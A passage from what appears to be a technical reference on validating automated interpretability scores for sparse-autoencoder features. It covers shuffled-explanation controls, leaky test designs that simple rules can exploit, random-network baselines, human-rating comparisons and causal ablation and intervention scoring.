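| Shuffled explanation | The explanation, with one written for another feature | The scorer gets its answers from something other than the explanation |
| Explanation-free rule | The scorer, with a rule that uses only the layout of the test items | The items give away their answers, so an equally high score from a real scorer is no evidence for the explanation |
| Random model or dictionary | The network, or the features under study | High scores don't require anything that the network learned, or don't require trained features |

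### Shuffled explanations

Paulo and colleagues gave their scorers explanations that belonged to other features. With these mismatched explanations, the median score was 0.51 for fuzzing, detection and embedding, and −0.02 for simulation. With the real explanations, the medians were 0.76 for fuzzing, 0.74 for detection and 0.29 for simulation. On average, then, these three scores depend heavily on the explanation.

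The results are less clear-cut for individual features. With shuffled explanations, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.45 to 0.57. Sampling noise alone, with 100 contexts of each kind, would put the middle half between about 0.48 and 0.52. The rest of the spread probably comes from explanations that happen to fit another feature, since a vague description of nouns or punctuation fits many. A quarter of the wrong explanations scored at least 0.57, so a fuzzing score of 0.57 is little evidence that a feature's explanation is right.

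A scorer fails the control if it does no better with the real explanation than with a shuffled one, but this doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is bad. Chen tried two small open models of the same general type as the commercial model Jev. Their simulation scores on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons averaged 0.012 and 0.000, and neither model did detectably better with the real explanations than with shuffled ones. GPT-4's simulator averaged 0.160 with the same explanations and text, so the small models were the problem, not the explanations.

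A large drop in score from shuffling the explanations can greatly overstate how much they help, as another of Chen's experiments shows. Chen trained a small network to predict active tokens from an explanation and a 17-token snippet from Neuronpedia. On 100 new features, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.526 with the real activations. Shuffling the explanations left only 31% of that score, but the same network trained without any explanations scored 0.438, or 83% of the original. Shuffling lowered the score more because a wrong explanation misleads a network that has learned to rely on explanations.

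### Rules that ignore the explanation

An explanation-free rule measures directly how much a test gives away. It may use the position of a token, the number and position of the marks, or the order of the passages, but neither the explanation nor the words.Suppose the rule uses only the number of marks, and let $P_+(k)$ and $P_-(k)$ be the shares of positives and negatives with $k$ marks. The best such rule says yes to every $k$ that is more common among the positives, and its balanced accuracy is

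$$\tfrac12\Big(1 + \tfrac12\sum_k \lvert P_+(k) - P_-(k)\rvert\Big)$$

For example, if 80% of the positives have one mark, 20% have three, and every negative has three, the sum is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and the best rule scores 0.9. If positives and negatives have the same distribution of marks, no rule of this kind can beat 0.5 on average.

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items, and the score with a shuffled explanation doesn't beat that rule. This standard is demanding because even an excellent explanation with a good scorer might fail it on items where a rule scores 0.97. Such a failure would show that those items can't be used to validate the explanation, not that the explanation is bad.

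### Counting marks in Neuronpedia's tests

Chen applied such rules to the tests of four public pipelines. The largest set is 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stored for 500 random features of a GPT-2 SAE, nearly all scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. As described in the section on fuzzing, Neuronpedia's code puts the same number of marks, $n$, on every negative in a run, usually more than on the positives.

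The simplest rule says yes whenever a passage doesn't have exactly $n$ marks. It needs to know $n$, which Chen supplies. Chen also tried two rules that don't need it:

| Scorer or rule | GPT-2, first 500 features | GPT-2, 500 new features | Gemma 2 2B, 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes unless there are $n$ marks | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Yes if there are fewer marks than the most in the run | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
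| Yes if the marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| Language-model scorers | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

On GPT-2, all three rules beat the language models, even though the models had the explanation. Chen found the two rules that don't use $n$ after looking at the first set of features, so the rules could have fitted that set by luck. They did almost as well on 500 new features, which makes this very unlikely. On Gemma, only the rule that uses $n$ was clearly ahead. The rule based on the largest count was ahead by 0.043, but with only 27 runs this could easily be chance.

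A rule also has to get the direction of the cue right. Another of Chen's rules was to answer yes when a passage's mark count differed from the most common count in the run. It scored 0.173 on GPT-2, far below guessing, because most passages in a run are positives, so the most common count is usually theirs.

Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring code. That code also shuffles the passages into an order that depends on the random seed and $n$. The code reproduced the stored order in all 2,030 runs that Chen checked, so the rebuilt marks are very probably right.

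The positions of the marks distinguish positives from negatives as much as their number does. GPT-2 snippets on Neuronpedia are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the ninth token is nearly always marked in the positives. The code resets its random seed before marking each negative, so the marks fall in the same few places, which rarely include the ninth token. A rule that classifies a snippet as positive if its ninth token is marked scores 0.979. If the positions in the negatives were truly random, the rule would score 0.880 on average but outscore the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs.

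EleutherAI's current Delphi library has a similar flaw. Chen rebuilt its default test with 32-token windows and found that every negative had a mark at position 24, counting from zero, compared with 4.3% of the positives. Answering yes whenever position 24 has no mark scores 0.978. Centring the windows on the strongest activation moves the positives' marks to position 24 too, so that rule no longer works. But the negatives' second mark then identifies them, and a rule based on it scores 0.994. SAEBench also centres its windows but avoids the problem because it uses detection and shows no marks.

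### Position and order in simulation tests

Centred snippets give away even more in simulation, where the scorer has to find the active tokens. Suppose a test has 25 snippets of 17 tokens, and the feature fires equally strongly on the middle token of 20 of them and nowhere else. A rule that predicts 1 on every middle token and 0 elsewhere gets 20 true positives, 5 false positives, no false negatives and 400 true negatives. Its correlation is

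$$r = \frac{20\cdot 400 - 5\cdot 0}{\sqrt{25\cdot 20\cdot 405\cdot 400}} \approx 0.889$$

The rule scores slightly lower on real features because some of their activity falls on other tokens and varies in strength. On the 500 GPT-2 features, 91.3% of the activating snippets had their strongest activation on the middle token, and the rule's average correlation was 0.732. Neuronpedia stores no simulation scores for these snippets, but Chen ran two simulators on 49 features. Jev scored 0.478 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.386, while the rule scored about 0.72. In Neuronpedia's newer Gemma runs, the windows have 127 tokens and the peak can be anywhere, so the cue is absent and the rule scored 0.003.

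On OpenAI's test sets for GPT-2 XL neurons, predictions can outscore GPT-4's simulator without using the explanation, just by separating strongly activating passages from the rest. Predicting each passage's true mean activation throughout that passage would have scored 0.288 on Chen's 400 neurons, against 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator (see the section on simulation). That requires the real activations, but the order of the passages is enough to beat GPT-4, because OpenAI's files list the five strongest passages before the random ones. Predicting 1 throughout those five passages and 0 in the rest scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

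GPT-4 never saw the order of the files, so it couldn't have used this cue. But a pooled score of 0.2 on this test doesn't require any ability to find the right tokens.

### Whether scorers use the cues

A cue inflates a score only if the scorer uses it. A language model that sees five passages at a time and gets no feedback on its answers may have no basis for using the number of marks as a cue.

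Chen tested this by comparing positives from the same run. Gemini accepted a positive 24 percentage points less often if its middle token had no mark, as expected if it used the position cue. For Llama, the difference was 3.6 points, which could be chance. Positives with unusual marks might be harder to judge, but that alone would explain the results only if it affected Gemini far more than Llama, since both models judged the same passages. Neither model was less likely to accept positives that had $n$ marks, as the negatives did, so there was no sign that either model used the count.

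A more direct test is to remove the cues and score again. Chen gave each negative the marks of a positive of the same length and left the text, the explanation and the order unchanged. The rules based on the count and on the middle token fell to 0.499 and 0.494. The average score of Llama 3.1 70B, run locally, changed by −0.001 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003). Llama evidently had not used the marks as a shortcut, although doing so would have given it a nearly perfect score.

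Chen could not retest Gemini, the scorer that showed signs of using a cue, because its provider had shut the model down by then. Chen used Gemma 3 27B instead, and its average rose by 0.028 when the cues were removed. If anything, the original marks had made the task harder for Gemma.

The cues could also distort the ranking of features, for instance by favouring those whose activity is concentrated on the middle token. Chen compared Jev's simulation scores for 49 features on Neuronpedia's snippets with its scores on new text that had no position cue, and found a rank correlation of 0.732. The snippet scores had a lower rank correlation, 0.512, with the scores of the middle-token rule, so they partly followed the cue. By the criterion Chen had fixed in advance, the test did not show that the cue reordered features.

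This does not show that the order is safe. To check whether the test could detect a problem, Chen planted a cue by repeating the token with the strongest activation. Jev's scores rose by 0.063 on average, but the order of the features barely changed, so we still don't know whether the test can detect a real reordering. Published rankings may be sound, but the evidence so far covers one scorer and 49 features of one SAE.

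### Scores on text without the cues

For the clean text, Chen cut 64-token windows from web pages so that the strongest activation fell at a random position in each. Most features had five such windows and five random ones. The middle-token rule scored 0.003 on this text, and even the best single position, chosen afterwards, scored 0.015.

On this text, the simulators still did much better with the real explanation than with a shuffled one:

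| Simulator and test | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation | Best rule without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, clean windows | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, clean windows | 0.194 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| Jev, GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 | 0.227 |

On the clean windows, Jev scored higher with the real explanation than with a wrong one for 46 of the 49 features, and Llama did for 41, so these scores clearly depend on the explanation. The GPT-2 XL neurons show why both controls are needed. Jev's score on them also drops sharply when the explanation is wrong, but a simple rule still beats it because the strongest passages are listed first.

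The position cue probably doesn't explain why Jev scored higher (0.478) on Neuronpedia's snippets. In the comparison of window lengths in the section on simulation, centring the strongest activation lowered Jev's score by only 0.006.

Llama's 0.194 is less impressive against a stricter baseline, a rule that scores 0.171 by using the real activations to pick the best position for each feature. Jev beat this baseline on 38 of the 49 features and Llama on only 25. With ten windows per feature, some position will always seem to predict the activations by luck, so a small test can make a modest score look better than it is.

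Cutting new windows also requires recomputing the activations correctly. GPT-2's internal state at the first position has a norm about 29 times the median of the other positions, so a special start-of-text token normally occupies that position. When Chen left this token out, the first real word took its place and received a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation. The recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.082 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.978 when the start token was present.

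Chen recommends four changes to how researchers build tests and report scores:

- **Report the best explanation-free rule** beside every score, computed on the same items.
- **Cut windows at random offsets**, and include the start-of-text token when computing activations.
- **Match the marks in fuzzing**, so that negatives have the same distribution of marks as positives.
- **Report the within-context part** of a simulation score as well as the total.

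All four checks take little compute, and the first needs no further calls to a language model. Matching the marks removes only the cues in the marks, so a fuzzing scorer can still reject many non-activating passages by their topic.

Joining snippets is a poor substitute for random offsets. Chen first tried combining four of Neuronpedia's snippets into one passage, and Jev scored 0.476. But the strongest activations were in the middle of each snippet, and a rule that predicted activity at those four places scored higher, at 0.496.

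### Random dictionaries and random transformers

Even if a score depends entirely on the explanation, it may not show that the feature reflects anything the network learned. Two random baselines address this problem, but their results seem to conflict.

Paulo and colleagues tested an untrained dictionary of 131,072 random directions, counting the 50 with the largest activations at each token as active. The rest of the pipeline stayed the same, so an explainer described each random feature from its activating contexts. The median scores were 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, barely above the 0.51 for shuffled explanations. Four trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.73 and 0.81 on fuzzing and between 0.70 and 0.83 on detection.

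*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomised the network instead, and trained a new SAE on each version. The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting weights, before any training | Also the starting values |
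| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random numbers with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Random in the same way |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random in the same way | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | New random numbers every time a token occurs |

A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the network. In the three randomised versions, each token still has a fixed embedding, so the word "papers" always enters as the same numbers, whereas in the noise control its numbers are different every time.

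The SAEs had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 random features. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing curves of the trained and randomised versions overlapped at the layers tested, while the noise control stayed near an AUROC of 0.5. Detection results were similar. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, and this gap was smaller in larger models. This fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

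Changes to the SAE don't seem to explain the result. On the 160-million-parameter model, the order of the versions stayed the same with dictionaries from 16 to 128 times the width of the layer. SAEs trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results on two of the models.

The two studies randomised different parts of the pipeline, so their results are compatible:

| | Trained dictionary | Random dictionary |
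|---|---|---|
| **Trained transformer** | High scores | Close to chance |
| **Random transformer** | Often similar to a trained transformer | – |

A random direction in a trained network responds to an arbitrary mixture of things, so the contexts that activate it have little in common and no short explanation fits them. Paulo and colleagues' result therefore shows that the pipeline doesn't give high scores to arbitrary features, and that training the SAE matters. A transformer with random weights still carries information about its input, and an SAE trained on it can find directions that respond to particular tokens. An explanation such as "the word *papers*" can then be true, and its high score correct, even though the network has learned nothing.

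A short calculation shows why random weights needn't destroy this information. Suppose the input $x$ to a layer is a sum of a few active features, written $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The same few features are active but their directions are new, so an SAE may still be able to recover them. A real transformer is more than a single matrix, but when the researchers passed artificial data of this kind through small random networks, the outputs also seemed to stay sparse or become sparser. The researchers leave open which of these effects explains the high scores.

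Some features in the untrained networks look convincing at first sight but follow spelling rather than meaning. One in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on "trainers", and its explanation begins "Nouns denoting people who train others". But its strongest examples include Asics trainers, which are shoes, and task trainers, which are medical simulators. Another feature, from a re-randomised version, fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. An explanation in terms of meaning could still score well for such a feature when tested against random negatives.

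To measure the difference, the researchers calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If a fraction $p_v$ of a feature's total activation falls on token $v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

The entropy is zero for a feature that fires on a single token and grows as the feature's activity spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, average entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers contain more abstract features. It was usually lower in the randomised models and did not rise in the same way. The trained models also had some features with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores, which means their explanations captured something common to many different tokens. In the randomised models, higher entropy generally went with lower scores.

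Entropy is only a rough measure of what a network has learned. The "stop" feature used throughout this reference would have an entropy of zero because it activates on only one word, but its activation also depends on a negation earlier in the sentence. So low entropy doesn't show that a feature ignores its context.

A high average score for a dictionary shows that short explanations fit many of its features, but a dictionary of single-word features can also have a high average score. The researchers don't conclude from this that SAEs on trained networks find nothing of interest.

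### Random feature directions

A third kind of baseline keeps the trained network and trains only part of the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to ask whether an SAE needs to learn its feature directions to score well. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. Korznikov and colleagues restricted either the encoder, which decides when each feature is active, or the decoder, which contains the directions:

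- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

For each of 200 features per dictionary, GPT-4o mini wrote an explanation from up to 15 strongly activating passages and then used it to classify 50 activating and 50 random passages, which is a form of detection. The average accuracy was 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for one with a soft-frozen decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

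The 0.88 is less surprising given that detection never uses the decoder's directions. It tests when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and training could freely change the encoder in the soft-frozen dictionary. The limit of 0.8 also leaves room for training to improve the directions. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that start, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of closely matching an arbitrary true feature, but a partial match may be enough.

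The frozen encoder is closer to Paulo and colleagues' random dictionary, because in both cases random weights largely determine when a feature fires. Both did much worse than trained dictionaries. Still, 30% of the frozen encoder's scores were above 0.7, a larger share than for the random dictionary, where three quarters of the detection scores were at or below 0.59. This may be because training could raise a feature's threshold until it fired only on its most extreme inputs, which may have more in common. The studies also used different models, explainers and test sets, so the comparison can't show why the scores differ.

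These results suggest that detection scores are sensitive to random firing patterns but not to random directions. A good detection score therefore doesn't show whether a feature's direction is right, which matters when researchers use that direction to change the model's behaviour.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE, with the same data and settings, and running several random seeds where possible. They advise looking at the gap on each measure separately instead of giving a single pass or fail. Their detection scores come from one run per dictionary, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.88 could be noise. The baselines need much more compute than shuffled explanations or counting rules, as each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU. That much compute makes sense for testing a claim about a new kind of dictionary,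 but clean test items and a shuffled explanation are more relevant to a claim about the explanation of a single feature.

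## Comparing scores with human judgement and causal effects

Even a score that depends only on the explanation can mislead people who use it. A scorer may read an explanation differently from a person, and an explanation that predicts when a feature fires may reveal nothing about how the feature affects the model's output. Researchers therefore compare scores with human judgements and change a feature's activation while the model runs to see how the output changes.

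### Human ratings

One early worry was that a simulator could find information in an explanation that no human reader would notice. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI's team checked for this in 2023 and found that people preferred explanations with higher simulation scores.

Paulo and colleagues measured the agreement for all their context-based scores. People rated 81 explanations on 700 contexts in total, with at least five contexts per explanation. They gave a 1 if the explanation was unrelated to the text, a 2 if it was vaguely related, a 3 if it was incomplete but present in the text, and a 4 if it described "the activation of the tokens". The average grade had these Spearman correlations with the automatic scores:

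| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

Fuzzing's leads of 0.09 over simulation and 0.10 over detection could be due to chance in a sample of 81. They are about 1.6 and 1.7 standard errors, assuming the three scores were related to each other as they were in the larger set of 800 explanations. The gap between fuzzing and embedding is too large to be due to chance.

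The rating task may also favour fuzzing. To give a 4, a rater has to compare the explanation with the active tokens, but a detection scorer isn't shown which tokens are active. One explanation of the "stop" feature, "*don't* or *won't* when *stop* comes next", names the wrong token. A rater would probably give it a 3, because it describes something in the text but not the active word. It gets a perfect detection score but does no better than guessing on fuzzing.

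The grades also seem to be worded for text in which the feature is active. If raters saw only activating contexts, the explanation "the word *stop*" would get a 4 every time, even though the feature also requires a negation. Fuzzing also tends to miss when an explanation is too broad, so the correlation of 0.69 is not evidence that it catches such explanations.

Paulo and colleagues also scored human-written explanations of 100 features. The median scores were 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, almost the same as the 0.76 and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 70B's explanations. The human explanations scored higher on simulation, at 0.36 against 0.29. People may have described more precisely which tokens the feature fires on, but then their explanations should also have scored somewhat higher on fuzzing.

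### Finding the odd one out

All of these scores depend on both the feature and its explanation. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose evaluate the feature without an explanation. A judge sees five contexts of 32 tokens with some tokens highlighted. Four contexts activate the feature, all from the same tenth of its activation range. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and the judge has to identify it. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

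Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and were right 65% of the time. On contexts from the strongest tenth, their accuracy was 78%. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was usually lower than theirs, but the two had a rank correlation of 0.85. This suggests that Claude was not relying on complicated patterns that people can't see.

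They then compared intruder accuracy with fuzzing and detection scores, both measured by F1. The Pearson correlations were:

| | Language model finds the intruder | Human finds the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.50 |

With 56 features, fuzzing's lead over detection is about 2.1 standard errors for the model judge and 2.5 for the human judge, so it is probably real. But part of the lead may arise because intruder detection and fuzzing both show highlighted tokens, while detection doesn't. The intruder's highlights fall on random tokens, so a judge could sometimes recognise it by its highlights, much as Chen's rules did in fuzzing tests.

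Intruder accuracy helps to show whether a low fuzzing score comes from a poor explanation or an unclear feature. If judges find the intruder easily but the fuzzing score is low, the feature probably has a recognisable pattern that the explanation missed, and a second explanation is worth writing. The food feature from the section on choosing test text may have been such a case. If both scores are low, the feature is probably noisy, or its pattern is hard to see in short passages.

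High accuracy doesn't mean that a feature has only one meaning, though. Suppose that a feature fires equally often on two unrelated things, such as citations and Korean text. Half the time, the four activating contexts split three to one. The judge then sees two odd contexts and has to guess between them. Otherwise the split is four to none or two to two, and the intruder is the only context without a partner or a group. The expected accuracy is

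$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.75$$

An explanation that covers only one of the two meanings would also get a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on detection if the scorer made no mistakes.

Intruder detection doesn't test a feature's exact boundary either. If four contexts contain "don't stop" and the fifth is about gardening, a judge can identify the intruder without noticing the negation.

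In another version of the task, all five contexts activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different tenth of the activation range. If a feature had one meaning and was simply on or off, the judge could only guess. When four contexts came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time. With the strengths reversed, it was right only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Weak contexts may be so varied that the judge mistakes one of them for the intruder. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features have more than one meaning, are not simply on or off, or both. An explanation can therefore correctly predict whether a feature fires but miss something that changes with its strength.

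### How many ratings a human score needs

Paulo and colleagues' human scores used an average of fewer than nine contexts per explanation. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) studies how many ratings a reliable human score requires, using neurons in vision models. It updates the crowdsourcing study described in the section on choosing test text.

Their raters saw an explanation with 15 images at a time and selected the images that contained the concept. In a trial with known answers, raters were wrong about 23% of the time, compared with 13% in the team's earlier trial. This makes rare concepts much harder to measure. At the earlier error rate, three yes ratings for a concept found in 1% of images gave a probability of about 0.75 that it was really there. At the new rate, the probability is only

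$$\frac{0.77^3 \times 0.01}{0.77^3 \times 0.01 + 0.23^3 \times 0.99} \approx 0.27$$

For their main study, the researchers chose to have three raters judge 180 images per explanation. These 540 ratings cost $2.16 per explanation. They expected the estimated correlation to be off by about 25% of its true value on average, or 20% if they combined the ratings with guesses from an image model. If the true correlation is 0.20, the typical error is 0.04 to 0.05, so 540 ratings can't reliably show which of two explanations is better if their correlations are 0.20 and 0.22.

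With fewer than 100 ratings per explanation, the image model's guesses alone were more accurate than a human study. With 100 to 1,000 ratings, combining people with the model worked best, and with more than 1,000, people alone worked best.

Careful raters also agreed with each other more. *Beyond Top Activations* measures this agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the ten trial neurons, crowd workers reached 0.395 and three of the researchers reached 0.774. In the main study, agreement among crowd workers was only 0.191 for one model and 0.274 for the other, partly because some explanations were ambiguous.

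These numbers won't carry over exactly to language-model features. Reading a 32-token passage takes longer than looking at a picture, and many SAE features are active in far fewer than 1% of contexts. Researchers would probably need to choose inputs at least as carefully for a human study of text features. Still, the results suggest that five ratings per explanation are enough to compare a type of score with human judgement across many features, but not to judge a single explanation.

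### Replacing real activations with predicted ones

An explanation that people accept can still describe activity that hardly matters to the model. Bills and colleagues tested this with ablation scoring. They ran the subject model with a neuron's real activations replaced by the simulator's predictions, and measured how much the output changed. As a baseline, they replaced the activations with the neuron's average. As Atkinson and Feucht give it, the score is

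$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=s(x))\,\Vert\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=\mu)\,\Vert\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ stands for the model's next-token probabilities at every position of a text $x$. In $m(x, n=s(x))$, the simulated activations replace those of neuron $n$, and in $m(x, n=\mu)$, the neuron's mean activation over all tokens does. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over positions. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$, this is

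$$\text{JSD}(P \Vert Q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P \Vert M) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q \Vert M)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. JSD is zero if the two distributions are identical. If simulated activations change the output by 0.002 on average and the mean activation changes it by 0.010, the ablation score is 0.8. A perfect simulation scores 1, one that does no better than the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

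Unlike correlation, this score depends on the scale of the predictions. A simulator that predicts 1 wherever the real activation is 10 almost removes the neuron's effect, so converting predictions into the neuron's units matters.

Ablation scoring can also penalise a broad explanation heavily. As a rough model, suppose that a feature is either on or off, that its mean is close to zero, and that every wrong activation changes the output equally. The baseline is then wrong on every active token, while the simulator is wrong on its misses and false alarms. In terms of the usual counts over tokens, the score is

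$$1 - \frac{FN+FP}{TP+FN} = \text{recall}\times\left(2 - \frac{1}{\text{precision}}\right)$$

The broad "stop" explanation from the section on simulation had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. Its ablation score would be −8, although its correlation was about 0.32.

Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI's team found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for ablation scoring and mostly used it because ablation scoring took a lot of compute. Even a perfect ablation score shows only that an explanation predicts a neuron's activity well enough to preserve the output. The explanation may still leave out what the neuron contributes to that output.

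### The 2023 audit of GPT-2 explanations

Huang and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's explanations predicted activity and whether they identified neurons with the right effect. To test prediction, they used the yes/no test from the opening section on 300 high-scoring explanations. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and wrote a sentence containing each one. To find activity that the explanation missed, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the active tokens fitted the explanation.

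The average F1 was 0.56 (precision 0.64, recall 0.50). Explanations assigned to random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real ones contained some information. But the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. The sample covered only simulation scores from 0.8 to 1, which limits any correlation, but within that range a higher score did not indicate a better explanation.

Some of the failures were systematic. One neuron had the explanation "days of the week", but it fired on days mainly when they followed the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" or "Facebook" after "on". Another supposedly responded to small or minor changes, but it fired about as strongly when the researchers replaced "minor" with "major" or "tiny" with "enormous". In most cases, though, the missed activity had no clear connection with the explanation, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

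The causal test copied neuron activations from one input to another. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". If a group of neurons represents the location, replacing their activations with those from a sentence about another country should change the answer to that country's capital. Huang and colleagues selected neurons whose explanations mentioned a concept such as locations, verbs or numbers, tried 256 pairs of inputs for each task, and counted how often the output changed as expected.

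On most tasks, these neurons did about as well as randomly chosen ones. Neurons with explanations about numbers did better than random, but still much worse than neurons selected because their activations followed the concept in the test inputs. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons selected by their activations accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The explanations therefore can't have done poorly only because concepts are spread across many neurons, since selecting different neurons from the same layers worked much better.

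The audit tested explanations that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for individual neurons in a 2019 model, so its figures don't apply directly to SAE features or newer explainers. Its test design can still be used for them. Swapping activations checks whether an explanation can help someone find the parts of a model to edit, which no score based on predicting activity can establish.

### Explaining what a feature makes the model write

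Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the contexts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues call these output features and propose intervention scoring to find them. The method tests a separate explanation written from the feature's effects.

1. For each feature, they took 40 activating passages from the corpus and cut each one off at the first token where the feature was active. Ten went to the explainer and 30 to the scoring test.
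2. They increased the feature's activation at the last token of each of the ten passages. Llama 3.1 8B saw which next tokens became more likely and wrote a short summary, such as "numbers".
3. Gemma 2 9B continued each of the 30 test passages by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified.
4. The scorer, again Llama 3.1 8B, read each continuation and calculated how probable the explanation was as a description of what the passage contained more of.

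For an explanation $z$, the score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\log p(z \mid g)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $G(x)$ is the distribution of normal continuations and $G_I(x)$ that of continuations with the feature amplified. If amplifying the feature raises the probability of "reputation" from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the contribution to $S$ is $\ln 20$, or about 3.

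The intervention has to be equally strong for every feature. Otherwise, a feature could get a high score only because the researchers amplified it so much that the model repeated one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted each intervention until it changed the next-token probabilities by a fixed average amount, measured by KL divergence.

On layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, trained features scored higher than random directions, and real explanations scored higher than shuffled ones. Scores were also higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output.

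Intervention and fuzzing scores had a slight negative correlation at layer 32. Features that were hard to describe from their inputs tended to be slightly easier to describe from their effects, so a filter based on detection might discard features like the "reputation" one from the section on disagreements. The correlation doesn't mean that a good description of a feature's inputs is a bad description of its outputs, because the two scores apply to different explanations. The scores had little correlation in layer 41 or in early layers, where intervention scores were low throughout.

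Amplifying a feature may also misrepresent its ordinary role, since the feature may push the model towards one topic when its activation is unusually high but have a subtler effect at normal levels. Ablation scoring stays closer to normal behaviour because accurate predictions leave the model almost unchanged, but it doesn't produce a description of the feature's effect.

### Testing inputs and outputs together

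Two approaches from 2025 test both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. *FADE*, which Puri and colleagues used to find the "belt" error, has four measures. Clarity tests whether text written to fit a description activates the feature, and responsiveness tests whether the feature responds to the concept in natural text. Purity tests whether it responds only to that concept. Faithfulness tests whether changing the feature's activation makes the concept appear more in the model's output. A feature can score well on the first three measures but poorly on faithfulness, which would make it useful for finding text about a concept but not for steering the model towards it.

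*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan, Agassy and colleagues, 2025) compared descriptions written from the text that activates a feature with ones based on the feature's effect on the output. The output-based descriptions better captured what the feature caused, and combining both kinds gave the best results on both input and output tests. A combined description of the "reputation" feature could give the contexts where the feature fires and the words it promotes, and each part would need its own score.

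## Using scores to rank features and compare dictionaries

Researchers use explanation scores for four purposes, and each needs a different kind of reliability:

| Use | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Ranking features | Differences between features are larger than the noise in each feature's score |
| Comparing dictionaries | Average scores don't depend on settings that differ between the runs |
| Choosing among explanations of one feature | The explanation that wins on the test contexts also wins on new ones |
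| Training an explainer | The score stays accurate for explanations written to raise it |

Ranking features and comparing dictionaries are sensitive to different errors in the scores. Noise in individual scores can make a ranking of features unreliable, but it mostly averages out when dictionaries are compared by their mean score over 1,000 features. A setting that adds 0.05 to every score leaves the ranking within a dictionary unchanged, but it can reverse a comparison between two dictionaries if only one was scored with it.

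### Measuring whether a ranking is stable

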